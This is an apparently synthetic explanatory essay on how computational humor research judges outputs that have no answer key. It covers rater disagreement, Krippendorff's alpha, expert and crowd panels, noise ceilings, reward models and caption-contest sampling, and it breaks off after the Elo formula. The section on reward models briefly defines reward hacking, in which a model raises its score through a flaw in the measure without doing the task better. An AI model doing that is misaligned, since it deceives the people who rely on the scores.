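# What Computational Humor Research Teaches About Evaluating Outputs Without Ground Truth

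## Why a joke has no answer key

Researchers in computational humor, a field within artificial intelligence and linguistics, build programs that write, recognize, explain or rate jokes. Hempelmann, Rayz and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum)*, list meetings on the subject going back to 1996. They note that researchers have often called humor "AI complete", meaning roughly that a machine able to handle it would have to be generally intelligent. The linguist Salvatore Attardo, who helped spread that idea, distanced himself from it in a keynote at the same workshop.

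Evaluation has been awkward for computational humor from the start because jokes have no ground truth, that is, no correct answer fixed independently of the evaluator. A researcher who writes a chess program, by contrast, can count its wins. Over thirty years, humor researchers have tried many substitutes, including panels of schoolchildren, magazine readers' votes, models that predict those votes, and language models used as critics. How well these substitutes worked matters outside comedy too, because developers now train AI systems on many other tasks that have no answer key.

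Binsted and Ritchie's *An implemented model of punning riddles* includes this riddle among the better output of their program JAPE: "What do you call a murderer that has fibre? A cereal killer." It is easy to check that "cereal" and "serial" sound alike, that a serial killer is a murderer, and that breakfast cereal contains fiber. These facts don't settle whether the riddle is funny, which depends on who hears it and in what circumstances. A child who has never heard of serial killers will miss the joke, and an adult may have heard it too often. "This is funny" means something like "this amuses people of a certain kind, hearing it in certain circumstances", but it doesn't specify the people or the circumstances.

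Binsted (1996), in *Machine humour*, her doctoral thesis on JAPE, regarded this dependence on an audience as an advantage. She argued that nobody can disprove the claim that something is art, whereas a joke can be tested simply by whether the audience laughs. An experimenter can check whether a program meets a set target, such as a given percentage of listeners finding the joke funny. That is true, but the experimenter picks both the percentage and the listeners, so the result depends on the audience as well as the joke. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, account for this statistically by treating humor labels as samples from a distribution of preferences, since another group of raters might have supplied different labels.

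### Three kinds of evaluation problem

Suppose a program is meant to sort a list, and its author has written tests for it. Whether the program passes is a checkable fact. A computer finds the answer in seconds, and the answer is the same whoever runs the tests. (The tests may be poor ones, and a program that passes them may still contain bugs, but that is a separate complaint.)

Unlike a joke, a research plan has a correct answer. If a laboratory proposes a route to a cheaper battery, the route will work or it won't, whatever the reviewers think. Finding out may take years and a large budget, so in the meantime the funder relies on experts' guesses, which could all be wrong.

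To judge whether the cereal killer riddle is funny is to judge how people react to it. A single rater can still make a mistake, by mishearing the pun or ticking the wrong box. But if nobody ever found the riddle amusing, under any conditions, it is hard to say what further discovery could show that it had been funny. Some jokes may deserve a laugh they never get, but that is a claim about merit, and a critic who makes it still has to say how merit would be measured.

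Battery plans and jokes are both hard-to-verify tasks, since nobody can check either one easily and reliably, but they differ in what disagreement between evaluators means. If two reviewers disagree about whether a battery will work, at least one of them is mistaken, and more evidence would in principle show which. If two listeners disagree about whether a riddle is funny, there may be no mistake to find. Averaging the reviewers' opinions can therefore improve an estimate of whether the battery will work, while an average of opinions about the riddle only describes the listeners.

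Real tasks often mix requirements that code can check with ones that need human judgment. SemEval-2026 Task 1, the humor-writing contest that Tikhonov and Ivanov entered, asked for jokes that respond to a news headline or include specified words. A few lines of code can confirm that the words are there, and the organizers left the rest to human voters.

### What theories of humor can and cannot settle

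If psychologists knew what makes things funny, a program could look for it and human votes would be unnecessary. In *What Makes Things Funny?*, Warren, Barsky and McGraw (2021) count more than 20 psychological theories and report that psychologists do not agree on the basic elements. Two families of theory matter most for computing.

The older family of humor theories starts from incongruity, something that violates the listener's expectations. On the incongruity-resolution view, a punchline first fails to fit what came before, and the pleasure comes from finding the reading that makes it fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* illustrates this with Mae West's line, "Marriage is a great institution, but I'm not ready for an institution." The listener takes "institution" in one sense, is confused when the word is repeated, and resolves the confusion by noticing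 the other sense.

Ritchie (1999), in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*, tried to turn the theory into something a computer could run but found no precise statement of it to start from. He distinguished two versions. In one, the set-up has an obvious meaning and a hidden one, and the punchline clashes with the first and brings out the second. In the other, from the psychologist Jerry Suls, the set-up need not be ambiguous, and the listener only has to find some rule by which the punchline follows from it. Ritchie also found that writers used "incongruity" for different things, including a clash between punchline and set-up, a contrast between two readings of the set-up, and plain absurdity or taboo in the hidden reading.

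A better definition of humor would not be enough to supply an answer key. The *Philosophy of Humor* entry points out that violated expectations can also produce fear or disgust, so theorists add conditions. The philosopher Michael Clark's version requires that the person enjoy the incongruity at least partly for its own sake. That may be an improvement, but it makes the audience's reaction part of the definition, when the reaction is what a test was supposed to predict. A joke's structure is not enough either. Another JAPE riddle runs "What do you call a lenient shelter? A lax deduction." Like the cereal killer riddle, it replaces a word in a stock phrase ("tax deduction") with one that sounds similar, but Binsted lists it among the failures because few children know the vocabulary.

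In the newer proposal, benign violation, McGraw and Warren (*Benign Violations*, 2010) hypothesize that people are amused when they see a situation as a violation of how things ought to be, see it as harmless or acceptable, and hold both views at once. Tickling fits because it is a mock attack by someone the victim trusts. So do many puns, which break one rule of language while obeying another. McGraw and Warren propose that these conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient, but whether they are met depends on how a person appraises the situation, and people appraise the same situation differently. In one of their experiments, 39 students read about a church that raffled off a Hummer SUV to its members. It amused 92 percent of those who never attended church and 62 percent of those who did. The sample is small, but the difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, because the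 churchgoers were more committed to the norm and so saw the breach as less benign. To apply the theory to a new joke, a researcher must already know how its audience will see it. The hypothesis, as stated, also only separates amusing situations from unamusing ones, so it can't rank two jokes that both qualify.

### From riddle rules to language models

JAPE (Joke Analysis and Production Engine), built by Kim Binsted and Graeme Ritchie at the University of Edinburgh, makes riddles by using rules to combine entries from an ordinary dictionary. The dictionary contains no jokes. It records what each word means and which words sound alike. For a riddle like the cereal killer, the program needs a stock phrase ("serial killer"), a word that sounds like part of it ("cereal"), and a fact about each. It then slots the facts into a ready-made question. No step estimates how funny the result is, so JAPE's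 makers had to find out separately whether the riddles were any good.

In Binsted and Ritchie's first trial, 14 volunteers scored 188 of these riddles from 0 to 5. The average was 1.5, and the researchers called the output "jokes, but pathetic ones". All nine riddles that got a 5 from one judge got a 2 or less from the other. Since the volunteers saw no human-written riddles, nobody could tell whether 1.5 was a poor score or typical for punning riddles.

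In an experiment for Binsted's thesis, 122 children at the Edinburgh International Science Festival, most of them eight to eleven years old, listened to tapes of short question-and-answer texts, all read in the same voice. Of the 200 texts, 100 came from an improved JAPE, 60 came from published joke books, 20 were sensible questions with true answers, and 20 were nonsense. For each text, the children marked whether it was a joke, how funny it was on a five-point row of faces, and whether they had heard it before. On average, 60 percent of listeners called a JAPE text a joke, compared with 81 percent for the joke-book riddles and just over 20 percent for the two kinds of non-joke. Among children who considered a text a joke, the average funniness rating was 3.14 for JAPE and 3.57 for the joke books.

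In *Evaluating humorous properties of texts*, Ritchie, Munro and colleagues (2008) went back to the data files and reported percentages much closer together than those above. They counted 80 JAPE texts and 60 non-jokes, and found 56 percent "joke" verdicts for JAPE, 61 percent for the human riddles, and 46 to 48 percent for the non-jokes. They do not explain why their figures differ from the earlier ones. The order is the same in both analyses, so it seems safe to say that the children preferred the joke books, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

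*Children's Evaluation of Computer-Generated Punning Riddles* (Binsted, Pain and Ritchie, 1997) reports the more flattering result that JAPE's most comprehensible texts did not differ significantly from published jokes. One way the thesis selected such texts was to drop every riddle containing a word that scored low for familiarity, concreteness or ease of imagining. The remaining 20 riddles were judged to be jokes 72 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the human-written ones. With so few riddles, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two were equal.

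Binsted reasonably defended the selection as fair, because writers and editors had already screened the joke-book riddles, while JAPE's had gone to the children with almost no screening. She wrote that automating this screening would require a system that could appreciate humor, which she thought would be very difficult to design. Much of the later work on evaluation has been an attempt to build such a system.

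In the years after JAPE, researchers mostly kept to narrow programs. Ritchie and Masthoff describe STANDUP, an interactive riddle generator that reworked JAPE's ideas between 2003 and 2007, and other groups trained classifiers to tell jokes from ordinary text. Large language models, which learn to continue text from large collections of writing, removed the need for hand-written rules, but they can repeat themselves. Tikhonov and Ivanov cite a 2023 study of ChatGPT in which over 90 percent of 1,008 jokes were repeats of the same 25. Their own contest system uses several models and techniques to generate 50 varied candidates for each prompt, then picks one. They argue that writing candidates is now often easy, and that the hard part is knowing which one an audience will like best.

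### Where the jokes and the verdicts come from

Research on computational humor often uses four collections, one of which comes from The New Yorker's caption contest. Each week the magazine prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. Its editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) assembles 14 years of these contests. For about 250 of them, it includes crowd ratings of "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny", more than 114 million in all. The paper scores a model's agreement with the editors separately from its agreement with the crowd because the two audiences have different tastes.

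Jokes on Reddit come with users' upvotes and downvotes, but those votes depend on a post's visibility and timing as well as its humor. For the Humicroedit dataset, people changed one word in a news headline to make it funny, and other people rated the result. In Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game, players improvise funny answers to a prompt, often a picture, and users of its online versions vote on the answers.

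### Reward models, judges and oversight

With enough verdicts of this kind, a developer can train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number as its score. The usual training data are pairwise comparisons: a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects scores with choices. If outputs A and B have scores *s*(A) and *s*(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

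P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored output's chance to about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

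Suppose 60 of 100 people choose A over B. Under the formula, the best-fitting lead for A is the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.4. The split may reflect two tastes in the audience if A and B are jokes, but if they are battery research plans and the question is which will work, 40 experts may simply be wrong. The reward model receives the same data in both cases, so it learns the same score.

Developers use such scores in several ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Preference optimization changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and GRPO, a reward model scores the language model's outputs, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more probable. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred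 output relative to the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning is simpler, since the model just learns to imitate chosen examples. Optimizing against a score risks reward hacking, where the model raises its score through a flaw in the measure without writing funnier jokes.

An LLM judge requires no training on preference data. The developer gives a general-purpose language model the outputs and an instruction, such as to choose the funnier of two captions or to score each against a rubric (a list of written criteria), and records the result. This is far quicker and cheaper than recruiting people, but the developer must still collect human verdicts, at least on a sample, to find out whether the results match the judgments of any human audience.

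Both tools assume that people can judge the work if asked. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to help people supervise AI when the work is too long or too technical for them to judge easily on their own. One proposal has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Another gives the human an AI critic that points out possible errors. Researchers commonly test such methods on questions whose answers they know but withhold from the judge, counting how often the judge, with help, answers correctly. A joke has no correct answer, so researchers who test an oversight method on humor can compare its verdicts only with those of other people.

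## How much people disagree about what is funny

People often agree very little about how funny a joke is, so anyone who checks a verdict on a joke against other people's verdicts needs to know how closely those people agree. Some of the disagreement comes from error. A rater paid by the batch may stop reading halfway, misunderstand the instructions, or give the same joke a 2 on Monday and a 4 on Thursday. People also differ in taste. One person likes puns and another doesn't, and both would give the same answers again next month.

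Whether someone finds a joke funny also depends on context. Someone who laughs at a joke in a comedy club may not laugh at it on a survey form, and a joke about last week's news stops being funny once people forget the news. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022) list as a limitation in *Don't Take it Personally* that their ratings don't account for who tells the joke, which can change how a listener takes it.

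More careful raters would reduce error, but their tastes would still differ. A researcher could estimate error by asking the same people to score the same jokes twice, and could study context by changing the teller or the setting. Most humor datasets contain one score per person per joke, which mixes error, taste and context.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which raters match, but this can mislead. If nearly every text in a set is a joke, two raters who say "joke" every time without reading will agree perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that raters show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

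α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means that two people's ratings of the same joke are, on average, no closer than two ratings drawn at random.

Suppose two raters label four texts "joke" or "not a joke". They both label the first two "joke" and the third "not a joke", and they split on the fourth. They disagree on one text in four, so D_o is 0.25. Five of the eight labels are "joke" and three are "not a joke", so two labels drawn at random without replacement differ with probability (2 × 5 × 3) / (8 × 7), or about 0.536. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.536, or about 0.53, although the raters agreed on 75 percent of the texts.

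With numerical scores, researchers usually treat a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one, for instance by squaring the difference. Differences in strictness then lower alpha, as do differences in preference. Suppose one rater gives three jokes 1, 2 and 3, and another gives the same jokes 3, 4 and 5. Their scores for each joke are two points apart, so the average squared difference is 4. Two scores drawn at random from the pool of six also have an average squared difference of 4, so alpha is 0 even though both raters rank the jokes in the same order.

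### Twenty raters for every joke

Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) organized HaHackathon, a competition for programs that detect and rate humor, and describe it in *SemEval-2021 Task 7*. They collected 10,000 short texts, 8,000 from Twitter and 2,000 from a collection of Reddit jokes. Twenty people rated each text, five from each of four age bands between 18 and 70. Each rater first said whether the text was meant to be humorous, whatever they thought of it. Those who said yes then scored its funniness from 1 to 5 or chose "I don't get it". Raters also said whether the text was offensive and, if so, how much.

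The organizers tried to limit disagreement that came from missing context. All the raters were US citizens and native English speakers, and the humorous tweets came from accounts based in the United States. The organizers removed tweets about US politics, the pandemic and television characters, because topical jokes become hard to follow. To catch people who had misread the instructions, they checked each rater's answers on the Reddit jokes, most of which have an obvious set-up and punchline. They replaced anyone who recognized fewer than 60 percent of these as intended humor, which removed 301 of 2,364 rating sessions.

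After screening, agreement among raters (alpha) was 0.736 for whether a text was meant as a joke, 0.518 for how offensive it was, and only 0.124 for how funny it was. The first figure is partly a result of the screening, which removed people who disagreed on that question. The last is probably lower than it would be on a more varied set, since raters scored funniness only for texts they had already called humorous. Even so, these raters mostly agreed on whether something was a joke, while their funniness scores agreed only slightly more than chance.

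*Crossing the Line* (Meaney, 2020) reports that in earlier competitions alpha was 0.1625 for the funniness of Spanish tweets from fifty accounts and 0.64 for news headlines in which people had changed one word. Meaney suggests that people agreed more about the headlines because the headlines allowed only one narrow kind of humor. The Spanish raters were also unpaid volunteers on an open website who did not have to show that they spoke Spanish. HaHackathon fixed those problems, but its alpha was no higher. Sloppy data collection is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people disagree about a broad mix of jokes.

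### What an average hides

Most datasets reduce the ratings of a joke to their mean. If five people give a joke a 1 and five give it a 5, the mean is 3. If all ten give another joke a 3, its mean is also 3. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 4 for the first joke and 0 for the second. A program trained to predict means would learn to treat the two as equally funny, although only the first joke delighted any of the raters.

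Real jokes with the same mean rating can also divide people to different degrees. Meaney's (2024) doctoral thesis lists two of the Spanish tweets, each with five ratings and a mean of 2.6. In one, somebody asks whether this is the meeting for people who are always late and is told it was yesterday. It scored 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4. In the other, a man answers his partner's question about her weight by confessing to an affair with her sister. It scored 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5. Five ratings are too few to say much about either tweet. But when Meaney looked through the tweets whose scores clustered at 1 and 5, many were disparaging jokes about race or gender, which is why HaHackathon also asked about offense.

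When two jokes have the same mean rating, which one is better depends on its purpose. A comedian with a loyal following might prefer the joke that some people love, while a company choosing one for its chatbot might take the joke nobody minds. The mean doesn't distinguish between them, so the organizers of HaHackathon also asked competitors to predict which jokes would divide people. They called a joke controversial if the variance of its ratings was above 1.79, the median in the training data.

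Competitors did badly at predicting which jokes were controversial. The winning program was right 49.4 percent of the time, while the best program at telling jokes from other texts was right 98.2 percent of the time. The winner's F1 score on controversy was 0.630. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of controversial jokes a program finds with the share of its "controversial" labels that are correct.) Five teams tied with 45.37 percent accuracy and an F1 of 0.6242. A program that answered "controversial" every time would get those same scores if 45.37 percent of the test jokes were controversial. In that case, a program that always answered "not controversial" would have been right 54.6 percent of the time, more often than any of the leading teams.

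A lead of 0.006 in F1 over a constant answer is thin evidence that the competing systems had learned something, though Meaney and colleagues thought they had. The organizers also calculated how well a program could do if it knew every joke's true average rating and called any joke above some cutoff controversial. The best cutoff gave an accuracy of only 58 percent, so even a perfect prediction of the average would be little help in predicting how much people disagree.

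The labels may be part of the problem. A variance estimated from 20 ratings has a standard error of roughly half a point at this level, so another 20 raters would have moved many jokes across the 1.79 cutoff. The organizers also counted "I don't get it" as 0, so a joke that half the raters love and half don't understand can have a similar variance to one that half love and half dislike.

### Whose taste the ratings record

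In a 2020 paper, Meaney argued that researchers should record who their raters are. Meaney pointed out that humor varies between cultures, between groups within a culture, and even within one person from one mood to another, whereas people in any culture can agree on whether a photograph shows a dog. Averaging everybody's ratings treats these differences in humor as measurement error. Meaney proposed collecting raters' age, gender and education, finding which of these produced the most agreement when used to group raters, and then averaging within each group.

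In a small pilot, Meaney asked ten people aged 18 to 25 and ten people in the oldest age band to label texts as humorous, offensive, both or neither. On a joke that rated women using blackjack scoring, seven of the older raters chose "offensive" alone, compared with three of the younger ones. Three of the younger raters and none of the older ones chose "humorous and offensive". The result was encouraging, but with one joke and twenty people, it could only justify a larger study.

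HaHackathon was that larger study. Contrary to the main hope, Meaney reports in the thesis that agreement within age groups and within gender groups was about the same as overall agreement, or lower. Two women of the same age may find different things funny.

Differences between groups were small. Meaney and colleagues used more than 120,000 ratings to compare men's and women's average funniness scores for the same text. Men's average was higher in 53.3 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The result is statistically significant, as even slight differences tend to be in a dataset this large. Raters aged 26 to 40 gave the highest scores, and those aged 56 to 70 were the most likely to say they didn't get a joke.

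Women also chose "I don't get it" for 7.4 percent of their ratings of the Reddit jokes, compared with 5.8 percent for men. The researchers cite earlier work in which women tended to say outright that they didn't understand a joke, while men only hinted at it by asking questions, so the difference need not mean that women understood fewer jokes.

Groups of raters can differ little on average but widely on particular jokes. In one text from the dataset, the speaker claims to "help blind kids" and then explains that "blind" is a verb. Women gave it average scores of 1.3 for funniness and 2.2 for offensiveness, while men gave it 2.0 and 0.17. The researchers picked this example from the texts on which men and women differed most about offense, so it isn't typical, but it suggests that demographic information is more useful for some kinds of joke than for jokes in general. When Meaney gave a prediction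 model a written description of each rater, the model did much better on the data used to tune it, but on new data it did slightly worse than a model that saw only the joke.

Even if age and gender explain little of the disagreement, readers still need to know whose taste an average rating describes. HaHackathon's raters, for instance, were mostly white and politically liberal. Few researchers report who their raters were. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (Loakman, Maladry and Lin, 2023) surveyed papers from 2018 to 2023 about programs that generate humor, irony or sarcasm, and found 17 that used human evaluators. The table shows how many of the 17 reported each detail about their evaluators.

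| Detail about the evaluation | Papers reporting it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited raters | 12 |
| Agreement between raters | 9 |
| Any demographic information | 7 |
| Raters' pay | 5 |
| Training given to raters | 4 |
| Raters' age, gender or social class | 0 |

All 12 papers that described how raters were recruited used crowdsourcing websites, where people do small online tasks for pay. Some of the demographic information was too vague to use. One paper said that its raters all came from a single country but blanked out the country's name. Another said only that its two evaluators had a better understanding of the language and its social and cultural diversity, which could describe ordinary native speakers or people with doctorates in sociology.

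Loakman and colleagues propose that every such paper include an "evaluation statement" that reports how many raters there were, how they were recruited and trained, their pay and background, and how much they agreed. They suspect that some researchers leave out modest agreement figures because they fear reviewers will blame the evaluation. Loakman and colleagues see a low figure as a finding about how subjective the task is. That seems right, though a low figure alone can't show whether the raters had different tastes or weren't paying attention. The details of training and recruitment help a reader decide which is more likely.

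### Experts instead of crowds

Another response to disagreement is to find better raters. JEST (Joke Evaluation by Skilled Testers), a 2026 benchmark, uses seven professionals who have written jokes for American television, with more than 120 years of combined experience. In *JEST*, Toplyn and Amir argue that crowd workers are poor judges of creative writing, while these writers have spent their careers hearing studio audiences react to short jokes. The researchers would have preferred to measure live audiences' laughter, but testing every joke on enough people would have cost too much.

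The benchmark has 80 texts, each made of an ordinary remark and a reply. ChatGPT wrote the remarks and some deliberately unfunny replies, and a joke-writing program called Witscript supplied the jokes. The experts scored each text from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). They were told to rate how funny it would be to an audience of typical American adults, not how funny they found it themselves.

That question differs from HaHackathon's because it calls for a forecast, which a large enough audience could show to be wrong. When two of these experts disagree, at least one has misjudged the audience. But no audience has rated the 80 texts, so nobody knows how accurate the forecasts are. Toplyn and Amir plan to compare the experts with a crowd, but no crowd has rated the texts either, so JEST can't yet show that experts are better judges than crowds.

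Its reliability of 0.87 looks far higher than HaHackathon's alpha of 0.124, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.87 describes an average over several raters, whereas alpha describes individual ratings. A standard formula, known as Spearman-Brown, connects them. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

R = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If alpha is treated as the reliability of a single rating, the average of HaHackathon's 20 raters has a reliability of about 0.74. JEST's seven experts had an alpha of 0.40, and the same calculation gives 0.82 for their average, which is the figure Toplyn and Amir report for the full panel. The experts therefore agreed more than HaHackathon's crowd, but their task was easier because some of the JEST texts were not jokes at all, and Toplyn and Amir had picked the 80 texts to range from unfunny to very funny.

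The 0.87 figure is for three of the seven experts. Toplyn and Amir chose the three whose ratings were spread most evenly across the four categories, and used the median of their ratings as each text's final score. These three also agreed with one another most and gave higher scores than the other four. Two of the excluded experts gave average scores of 0.51 and 0.35 on the 0-to-3 scale.

| | All seven experts | The chosen three |
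|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Texts given identical scores by all raters | 20% | 41% |
| Texts rated "not funny" by majority vote | 41% | 25% |
| Texts rated "very funny" by majority vote | 18% | 35% |

Averaging over fewer people normally lowers reliability. By the same formula, three typical members of this panel would have a reliability of about 0.67. Reliability rose to 0.87 here because the three people chosen happened to agree, so the figure is weak evidence of how well another three joke writers would match them.

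Toplyn and Amir say they chose these three because they wanted a benchmark that covered all four levels of funniness and thought a chatbot should be a generous audience. Both aims are sensible for a product, but neither is evidence that the three predict American audiences' reactions better than the other four do. Scores assigned at random would also be spread evenly across the four levels, so an even spread doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

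The average scores of the three and of the seven put the texts in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean an identical order), though this figure is somewhat inflated because the seven include the three. Either panel would probably do for choosing the funnier of two jokes, but for many texts the choice of panel changes whether the joke is judged funny at all.

### The noise ceiling

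Disagreement also limits how well any program can score when researchers test it against human ratings. Suppose 60 percent of an audience prefers joke A to joke B, and a researcher asks one randomly chosen person which is funnier. Even a program given the exact percentages can do no better than predict A every time, and it will be marked wrong 40 percent of the time.

Asking three people and taking the majority helps only a little. The majority picks A if all three choose it (probability 0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two do (probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 0.648, or about 65 percent. With 25 people, the same calculation gives about 85 percent. These percentages are noise ceilings, the highest expected accuracy any predictor can reach against labels made this way.

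A real test set mixes close calls with easy ones. The table shows the ceiling for pairs that divide people 60 to 40, for pairs that divide them 90 to 10, and for a test set with equal numbers of both.

| Pairs in the test set | One rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 splits | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| 90–10 splits | 90% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| Half of each | 75% | 81% | 92% |

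A reward model's accuracy is the share of test pairs on which it gives the higher score to the output that people preferred. On the mixed test set, an accuracy of 72 percent would be close to the best possible with one rater per pair, but would leave a lot of room for improvement with 25. Accuracy figures from different datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers also report how many people judged each pair and how often they agreed. With only one judgment per pair, nobody can work out the highest possible accuracy from the test set alone, because a pair that would divide raters evenly looks the same as one on which they would all agree.

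Developers can raise the ceiling on accuracy by dropping the pairs of jokes on which people were divided. Accuracy then goes up even if the model has not changed, but the result describes only the easy cases. Developers can also pay for more raters, which makes it clearer which joke most people prefer, but if 60 percent of the audience prefers joke A, the other 40 percent will still prefer joke B.

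The same limit applies to programs that predict average scores. Their correlation with the human averages can't be expected to exceed the square root of those averages' reliability. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) gives an example in which people rated how safe street scenes looked. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, close to HaHackathon's figure for funniness, and each image had 7.4 ratings on average, which put the ceiling at 0.737. The program's correlation was 0.262, so noisy ratings explained only part of its poor performance. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 0.86 for HaHackathon's averages.

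A model can become more accurate than the individual noisy judgments it learned from, though a test that uses equally noisy judgments won't show this because the noise puts a ceiling on scores. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers replaced half of a reward model's training labels with random ones. The model still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning questions, compared with 0.843 with no random labels. Random errors have no consistent direction, so they largely cancel out with enough examples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which noise had flipped about a third of 300,000 preference labels. Larger models still improved along the same kind of curve, though the researchers expect that noisy labels require more comparisons.

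When a task has a correct answer, researchers can raise the highest score a program can meaningfully reach by correcting the labels. *TamilEOT* (2026) concerns programs that detect when a person on the telephone has finished speaking. From a check of 197 clips, the researchers estimated that 97.1 percent of their labels were correct, and they warned that a program scoring much above that would be copying the labelers' mistakes. By listening to the clips again, they found that three of the human verdicts used in the check were wrong, whereas replaying a joke to someone who disliked it would not show that they were mistaken.

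The highest accuracy a program can reach in predicting which of two jokes a rater will prefer depends partly on the information it has about the rater. Suppose joke A is a pun, and the 60 percent of the audience who like puns always prefer it, while the rest always prefer joke B. A program given only the two jokes can predict at most 60 percent of individual votes correctly. If it were also told whether each rater likes puns, it could predict every vote.

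## Ways of asking: scores, choices, votes and laughter

The same people can judge the same joke differently depending on how researchers ask them. Researchers mostly use one of four methods: asking for a score, asking which of two jokes is funnier, counting votes on a website, or recording laughter.

### Scores

In pointwise rating, people score each joke on its own, and researchers average the scores. The method is cheap, and researchers can add new jokes without asking anyone to reread the old ones. The average also gives some idea of how funny a joke is in absolute terms. If a joke averages 4.5 out of 5, most raters enjoyed it, whereas a joke that people preferred to another may still be unfunny.

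The main difficulty is that people use the numbers differently. Among the seven writers who scored the JEST texts for Toplyn and Amir, the most generous gave an average of 1.74, about five times the strictest writer's. If the strictest writer had scored half of the texts and the most generous the other half, the second half would have looked far funnier even if both halves were equally good.

One remedy is to subtract each rater's own average from that rater's scores. This works if all the raters see a similar mix of jokes, but it erases any real difference between people who enjoy most jokes and people who enjoy few. It also can't fix the scores of someone who gives nearly everything a 0, because that person gives mediocre jokes and terrible ones the same score.

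Describing the points on a scale can give raters a shared standard. In the JEST instructions, a 1 might get a smile, a 2 would probably get a chuckle and a 3 would probably get a laugh. Anyone who averages these scores still assumes the step from a smile to a chuckle is as large as the step from a chuckle to a laugh.

A score may also depend on what the rater has just read. If the first few jokes are very good, the rater may judge the rest against them, a form of anchoring. Researchers can spread this effect across the jokes by shuffling the order separately for each rater. Toplyn and Amir put the JEST texts in one random order for all seven writers. If a strong text made the next one look weak, it could have done so for every writer, and the error would have looked like agreement.

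### Spending more ratings on promising captions

The largest collection of humor scores comes from The New Yorker's caption contest. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 250 million ratings of over 2.2 million captions, gathered over eight years. Visitors to the contest's website rate one caption at a time.

The contest typically receives about 7,000 captions and between 500,000 and a million ratings a week. It uses adaptive sampling, in which earlier ratings determine which captions people see next. Dividing the ratings equally would give each caption roughly 70 to 140, and most ratings would go to captions with no chance of winning. The sampling algorithms are called multi-armed bandits, after a gambler who has to work out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them.

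*A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos, 2017) describes one such procedure, designed with the contest in mind. Bob Mankoff was the magazine's cartoon editor. The procedure collects one rating for every caption, then calculates a range for each that probably contains its true average. This range narrows as ratings come in. The next two ratings go to the caption with the highest average so far and to the rival whose range reaches highest. These steps repeat until the leader's entire range is above every other caption's range. In two simulations with 1,000 options, the worse half of the options received about 15 percent of the samples in one and 25 percent in the other.

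This is a sensible way to find a winner, but it spreads the ratings very unevenly. According to Zhang and colleagues, serious contenders receive 1,000 to 5,000 ratings and unlikely captions fewer than 100. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so, other things being equal, an average from 100 ratings is five times as uncertain as one from 2,500. If a model were trained on the individual ratings, each contender would also appear in the training data at least ten times as often as each unlikely caption.

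Adaptive sampling also biases the averages downward. Nie, Tian and colleagues prove this for a broad class of adaptive algorithms in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017). Their simplest example has two options and three ratings. Suppose captions A and B each amuse half of all readers. A different reader judges each caption, and a third reader judges whichever did better, or A if they tie.

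If the first reader likes A, A always gets the third rating, which is positive half the time, so A's average ends up at 0.75 on average. If the first reader dislikes A, A gets another chance only if B also failed. With that second rating, A's average comes to 0.25, and without it, it stays at 0. Putting the cases together gives

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.4375

although A's true figure is 0.5. Further ratings correct a lucky start, but an unlucky caption may never get them. The bias is probably much smaller when even the neglected captions have dozens of ratings. It is still a reason to be careful about treating a low average in this dataset as proof of a bad caption. Researchers who want unbiased averages can set aside some ratings for captions picked at random and calculate the averages from those alone.

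Even thousands of ratings may not settle which caption is best. *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2020) reports that 8 captions had average ratings within 20 percent of the top caption's in one week of March 2016, and 187 did the following week. Naming a single winner is much less informative in the second week, because readers liked many other captions nearly as much.

### Choosing the funnier of two

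In a pairwise comparison, a strict rater and a generous one can give the same answer, so differences in how people use a scale no longer matter. Researchers often report Bradley-Terry scores, whether for jokes or for joke-writing systems, on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If *i* and *j* have ratings R_i and R_j, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

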